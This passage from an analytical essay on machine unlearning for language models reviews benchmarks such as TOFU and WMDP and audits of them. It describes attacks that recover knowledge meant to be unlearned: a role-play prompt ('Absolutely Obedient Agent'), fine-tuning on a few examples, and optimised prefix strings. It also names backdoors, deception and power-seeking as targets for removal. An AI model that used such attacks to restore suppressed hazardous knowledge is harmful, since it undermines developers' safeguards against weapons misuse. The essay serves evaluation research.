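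Lynch and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid words specific to Harry Potter. The model had to write those words to get a high familiarity score, but it could answer the trivia questions with just "A" or "B". The familiarity test therefore measured how well the fine-tuning had suppressed those words, while the trivia test came closer to measuring what the model knew.

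Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found slightly better results for the method in a later audit, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* They scored answers by their overlap with the correct ones, and the average fell from 0.973 to 0.568 after unlearning. Adding an instruction to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" before each question raised it to 0.779. However, they used only 35 questions, after discarding those that the original and unlearned models both got right or both got wrong. That selection makes the unlearning look more effective than it would on an ordinary set of questions.

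### TOFU and WMDP

Liu blamed this sort of confusion on a "desperate lack" of datasets and benchmarks, and thought two projects from 2024 were beginning to fix it.

TOFU makes the missing comparison possible by using invented facts. It has 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all of them, then tries to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, they can't have been in any model's pretraining data, and retraining takes little compute. Liu describes the original language model as the "retrained" one, but that model would not have been trained on any of the 200 authors. Thaker and colleagues compare against a model trained on only the retained authors.

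WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Liu says has more than 4,000 questions, has no retrained model to compare against. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores low on those questions and high on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The benchmark was released with an unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text. In the first results, as Thaker and colleagues reproduce them, RMU cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25%. The chemistry score stayed at 45.8%. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the score on virology, one of its subjects, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

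The virology result is not necessarily a failure. A model that had never read about dangerous viruses might well be worse at virology, but nobody knows how much worse. Without a retrained model to compare it with, WMDP can't show whether the result reflects collateral damage or successful unlearning.

Liu nonetheless predicted that benchmarks like these, built around an application, would be more practical for large models than example-by-example tests like the NeurIPS metric. A language model can express the same fact in many ways, so a low probability for one sentence is weak evidence that the model has unlearned it. He also expected the right measure to depend on the use, with verbatim repetition suited to personal information, for example, and a toxicity classifier's score to abusive language.

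Liu was right that researchers would adopt the benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% used separate sets of questions for forgetting and retention. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

### What the benchmarks missed

The scores may not mean much. Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the questions that were not intended as attacks on the model. In TOFU, they joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model unlearned by preference optimisation, which had learned to refuse questions about forgotten authors, refused both. Another method, ECO, which trains a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, blocked neither. Gradient ascent was the most robust, although its answers were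 worse overall.

In WMDP, they took the MMLU questions that the model was still supposed to be able to answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the hazardous texts. The original model generally did better than before, presumably because the new option was obviously wrong. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance, apparently because it had learned to fail when certain words appear.

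Methods that unlearn nothing can also score well on the benchmarks. On TOFU, a filter that searches for the forgotten authors' names and blocks the reply scored at least 99.7% on forgetting and 100% on retention. ECO had done well on WMDP partly because the test software began each MMLU question with a phrase that often included the word "college". Without the phrase, ECO's classifier was right only 37% of the time. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on half the questions. When they used it on the other half, accuracy fell to 31.7% on biology, about as low as with RMU, but stayed at 49.4% on virology. Such a filter may be a good safety measure, but it doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge.

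Low scores can also mislead because the model may still give the answer it was meant to forget. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model is asked which language a fictitious author writes in. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the reply's overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the correct language, "English".

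TOFU may also be too easy. When Chen and colleagues used Negative Preference Optimization on 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors, the model's score on questions about them fell from 0.732 to 0.264, and none of their audits raised it above 0.304. When they used it on ten real celebrities, the score rose from 0.794 to 0.868, so the unlearning had apparently done nothing. The two tests used different models and questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are plausibly easier to remove than facts learned throughout pretraining, and most of the requests Liu discusses concern pretraining.

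### Do the tests reteach the answers?

Other critics tried to recover the forgotten knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data undid RMU and one other method. In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, further training on five examples from outside the forget set raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost its level before unlearning.

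These results suggest that unlearning only hides knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, reply that some of the tests may put the knowledge back. Three of the researchers (Feng, Schwarzschild and Kolter) had helped create TOFU. The team took a model released before TOFU existed, trained it on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and tested it on different ones. Its accuracy improved significantly, although it had no knowledge of those authors to recover, so the questions must contain patterns that make the answers easier to guess. An unlearned model could benefit from the same patterns, and a tester would mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

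Feng and colleagues make a similar case against attacks that place an optimised string of text before each question. In one such attack, the string had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained those answers. They also showed that an ordinary model scored 53.8% instead of 39.9% when given a string optimised on a model that had memorised the test.

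The bit count shows only that the attack string had room for the answers. The original attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have come to contain the answers to the other 1,290. Feng and colleagues' stronger objection is to the format of the test. With the attack string in place, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when choosing a letter but 26.3% when writing out the answer. The attack may have restored the ability to pick an option more than any usable knowledge of biology. The ranking of methods also depended on the format. When models had to write the answer, RMU lowered the success rate of one memorisation test on biology and cybersecurity, while Negative Preference Optimization tended to raise it above that of the original model.

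The reply weakens some of the evidence against the Harry Potter model. Lynch and colleagues had also brought the model's familiarity with Harry Potter close to its original level by fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences from the books, but that training itself teaches the model about Harry Potter. The reply doesn't affect their trivia result, because those questions involved no training or optimised text. It also doesn't answer the criticism of the benchmarks, since Thaker and colleagues only reworded or recombined ordinary questions.

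Later audits still use WMDP but add harder tests. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds open-ended questions, because multiple choice misses some of the damage to a model's general abilities. It also finds that the methods that best resist relearning from related data are not the ones that best resist fine-tuning on unrelated data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) extends the tests to whole conversations. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs a range of attacks and reports the highest score that any of them achieves. Weapons knowledge calls for a worst-case figure, but each additional attack increases the chance that the test itself gives the model the answer. Feng and colleagues propose that testers limit and disclose how much information an attack could supply.

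Without an agreed standard, a company can also choose a test that its model passes. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* cites a case in which the same model passed one check and failed another, and warns that providers could publish only the favourable result. Thaker and colleagues would rather go back to using the retrained model as the standard, and recommend that researchers concentrate on unlearning fine-tuning data, where retraining is affordable. The results would be much easier to trust, but they would not cover the pretraining data that most of the dispute is about.

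## Who used the post, and what became of its case for safety

The most visible user of the post is a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia, whose article on machine unlearning cites Liu nine times. The editors call his division into access revocation and model correction a "widely used taxonomy", but cite only the post for this. They also mistakenly date Article 17 of the GDPR to 2014, much as Liu did. This hints that they took some of the history from him, but it is weak evidence because they cite other works at that point.

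In 2026 a critic on an AI safety forum opened with two definitions of unlearning, one from the encyclopedia and one from "a blog post from Stanford", Liu's post. The two are hardly independent, since the encyclopedia's opening sentence lists nearly the same things to remove as Liu's does. Slides for a 2025 course on trustworthy AI link to the post beside the question of how far a "concept" or a piece of "knowledge" extends, which Liu also raised.

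A GitHub reading list, *Awesome Large Language Model Unlearning*, also includes the post. A 2025 version of the list had 184 papers, 13 surveys and position papers, and only two blog posts.

Among research papers, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues cite the post in passing, while *zkUnlearner*, the cryptographic scheme for proving that a company has unlearned, uses it more substantially. *zkUnlearner* cites Liu for two motives, access revocation and model correction, and matches each to a kind of deletion. For access revocation, the company removes features, such as the pixels that show someone's face. For model correction, it removes classes, such as the "gun" label in an image classifier. The company retrains the model with those features or classes masked out and proves that it did so.

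This fits Liu's categories only loosely. A patient who withdraws wants her whole record removed, and a developer with a batch of mislabelled scans doesn't want to drop a whole class. Liu also thought correction didn't need proof, but this scheme provides it in both cases. The tests were tiny. For a neural network, proving a single training step on 50 examples took just under a second.

These citations show what people took from the post, but not how many read it. Later work was also not necessarily influenced by the post, because unlearning research was booming when it appeared. Bogen and colleagues counted 428 unlearning papers in 2024 up to 4 December, more than in all previous years combined.

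The same caution applies to Liu's invitation to the July 2025 roundtable organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Gray and Smith name the other academic researchers as A. Feder Cooper, Weijia Shi and Pratyush Maini, one of TOFU's creators. By then Liu and Cooper had co-written a large paper on unlearning, which would explain the invitation at least as well as the blog post does.

### The case for safety

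Liu traces safety concerns to a model's knowledge (a recipe for napalm), its behaviour (bias) and its capabilities (hacking websites). He suggests that unlearning could remove:

- hazardous knowledge, of the kind WMDP tests;
- poisons and backdoors, where an attacker has trained the model to respond to a hidden trigger;
- manipulative behaviour, such as deception or unethical persuasion;
- bias and toxicity;
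- tendencies to seek power.

Liu presents unlearning as one defence among several, to use after training alongside content filters and alignment fine-tuning, which trains a model to behave as its developers intend. He wants people to judge it by its trade-offs against them instead of "brushing it off" because it may lack guarantees. His one example is that unlearning is more adaptive than a content filter but costs more.

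That is a fair standard, since developers use filters that sometimes fail. But Liu doesn't carry out the comparison, and the problems on his list differ greatly. A backdoor comes from particular planted examples, so it makes sense to ask how a model trained without them would behave. Nobody could say which documents to leave out to get a model that doesn't seek power, so developers can't use a retrained model as the target for that problem.

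The safety argument was also older than the post, and Liu himself describes this use of unlearning as "gaining traction". Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, the other blog post on the GitHub reading list, dates from December 2023. In February 2024 Casper also co-wrote *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, led by a different Liu, Sijia Liu. Bogen and colleagues cite that paper among the works proposing unlearning as a way to limit harmful uses. They also quote a statement that unlearning can help remove capabilities that would aid people making weapons, from an international scientific report published in May 2024, the same month as Ken Liu's post. Researchers who later recommended unlearning for safety could have got the idea from any of these works.

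### Removal and suppression

Seven months after the post, Liu and more than 30 co-authors released *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. People often cite it as Cooper et al., because the first version listed Cooper first. A later version, which lists Bogen first, extends work published at NeurIPS 2025 and has eight joint first authors, including Liu. The paper is meant for policymakers as well as researchers, and its main criticism is that both groups treat removal and suppression as interchangeable.

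Removal works on the training data, so it can target only what the model saw. Bogen and colleagues contrast this with latent information, which a model can work out from what it saw. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model could infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no document states it and there is nothing to delete. Complex abstractions and skills, such as the notion of toxicity or mathematical reasoning, are at the far end of the same scale. Developers can try to suppress these, but they can't remove them by deleting a known set of examples.

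Much of Liu's safety list, including toxicity, manipulation and power-seeking, belongs at that far end. Bogen and colleagues add that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment. Liu had asked for unlearning to be compared with alignment fine-tuning as a separate tool, but for these items the two may be versions of the same thing.

The paper sets out five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

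1. **Suppressing outputs does not replace removing data.** The information may still be in the parameters, which matters if a law requires its deletion.
2. **Removing data does not guarantee suppression.** A model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
3. **A model is not the same as its outputs.** Suppose a developer retrains a model without one woman's records. A user who types in her address and other details might still get a correct guess about her health, based on what the model learned from similar people.
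4. **Outputs are not the same as their uses.** A harmless fact about one chemical reaction could be the step that a would-be poisoner was missing.
5. **Unlearning has side effects.** Removing some facts can change a model's answers about others that seem unrelated.

Their main safety example is high school chemistry. Someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary curriculum, but a developer who removed the whole subject to prevent this would remove far too much. They accept that some material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, is dangerous enough in itself to delete, but argue that most hazards come from combining facts that are harmless or useful on their own.

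Building a weapon also takes more than a formula, and how much a model helps depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has found a recipe elsewhere may need only an explanation of its difficult steps. Users can also paste in information the model has unlearned and ask it to reason from there. Bogen and colleagues point out that WMDP's multiple-choice format does not test for this.

Liu had already made parts of the argument in his post, where he warned that even exact unlearning of the examples in a request might not be enough. Both works describe unlearning as one tool among many. But the extended paper does not cite the post, and its acknowledgements trace the collaboration to conversations with the organisers of a workshop on generative AI and law. Liu had thanked four of his later co-authors (Kairouz, Koyejo, Liang and Triantafillou) for discussing the post with him or commenting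 on it. He kept working on the same ideas with some of the same people, but this does not show that the post shaped the paper.

The main difference between the two works is that Liu was answering people who dismissed unlearning for lacking guarantees, while Bogen and colleagues were answering people who expected it to produce a model that can do "everything but X". Bogen and colleagues doubt that the methods will improve much soon, and think regulators should judge whether a developer took reasonable steps, not whether the result was perfect. This is close to Liu's own standard for model correction, except that a regulator decides what is good enough.

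*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, such as mislabelled or outdated ones, and "unlearning" for cases where the examples are only a sample of what has to go, as with dangerous knowledge, backdoors or an artist's style. Unlearning in this sense can serve either of Liu's two motives. An artist who wants a style removed is revoking access and a developer who wants weapons knowledge removed is correcting a model, but both need the method to remove more than the examples they supply. The distinction is almost exactly the one Liu had drawn between fine-tuning on known examples and knowledge unlearning.

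The distinction helps the safety case because it changes what counts as a mistake. The paper mentions a "ripple effect", in which unlearning some harms also reduced others that were not in the forget set. This would be an error if the task were to remove only the listed examples, but for safety it is the aim. The distinction doesn't settle how far the effect should spread, and a model that loses knowledge of ordinary virology along with bioweapons may have unlearned too much.

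### Dual-use skills

The forum critic who quoted Liu's definition doubts that any boundary would work. Writing secure code requires understanding vulnerabilities, and so does attacking it. Organic chemistry is used to make both medicines and poisons. Even emotional support depends on knowing people's weaknesses, as manipulation does. If nearly every dangerous capability is also useful, developers can't remove the danger and keep the benefit.

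The critic also raises the problem that a model can reconstruct some deleted facts from others. Deleting the supporting facts too would remove harmless knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, and disabling the model's ability to draw inferences would cripple it. The developer could try to block only the unwanted inference, but the critic expects this to be hard to train because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so the result would probably be either easy to bypass or damaging.

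The critic still thinks unlearning might work for private data, less popular copyrighted works and other rare facts with few connections. Liu's priorities look almost like the reverse because he was asking how much proof each use requires, rather than what is achievable. He was strict about private and copyrighted data and relaxed about safety. His own claim that well-connected knowledge is harder to remove supports the critic's view, since hacking draws on much ordinary programming knowledge, while one person's address is connected to very little.

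These arguments rest on examples rather than experiments, and they depend heavily on the phrase "nearly every". The structure of the smallpox virus has far fewer everyday uses than the ability to write code. A model that has to derive a long procedure also has more chances to go wrong than one that can recite it, so unlearning could slow down an unskilled attacker even if it didn't stop an expert. That protection will shrink as models get better at reasoning.

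Researchers who work on unlearning have reached similar conclusions. Casper and three of the five people who proposed corrective unlearning co-wrote *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that dual-use knowledge keeps unlearning from being a comprehensive solution, because models can combine harmless information for harmful ends. It also warns that unlearning can conflict with other safety measures. For instance, a model that knows nothing about nerve agents might fail to recognise a request for one.

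### Filtering the data first

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, developers can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text on dual-use biology and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

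This is close to the retrained model that tests of hazardous knowledge usually lack, and it did much better than fine-tuning has so far. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, much as Bogen and colleagues had warned about removal in general.

The best defence of unlearning is that data filtering has to happen before training. A developer who discovers a hazard in a finished model would have to pay to train a new one on filtered data. Unlearning also stays with a model when people download it, unlike a content filter. Liu's comparison of trade-offs is useful here. For a hosted model, unlearning a narrow body of specialised knowledge can add protection that an attacker has to get past along with the content filters. For a model that anyone can download and retrain, the same edit offers much less protection, and filtering the data beforehand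 looks like the better choice. Neither approach does much about the power-seeking on Liu's list, because there is no obvious set of texts to filter out or unlearn.
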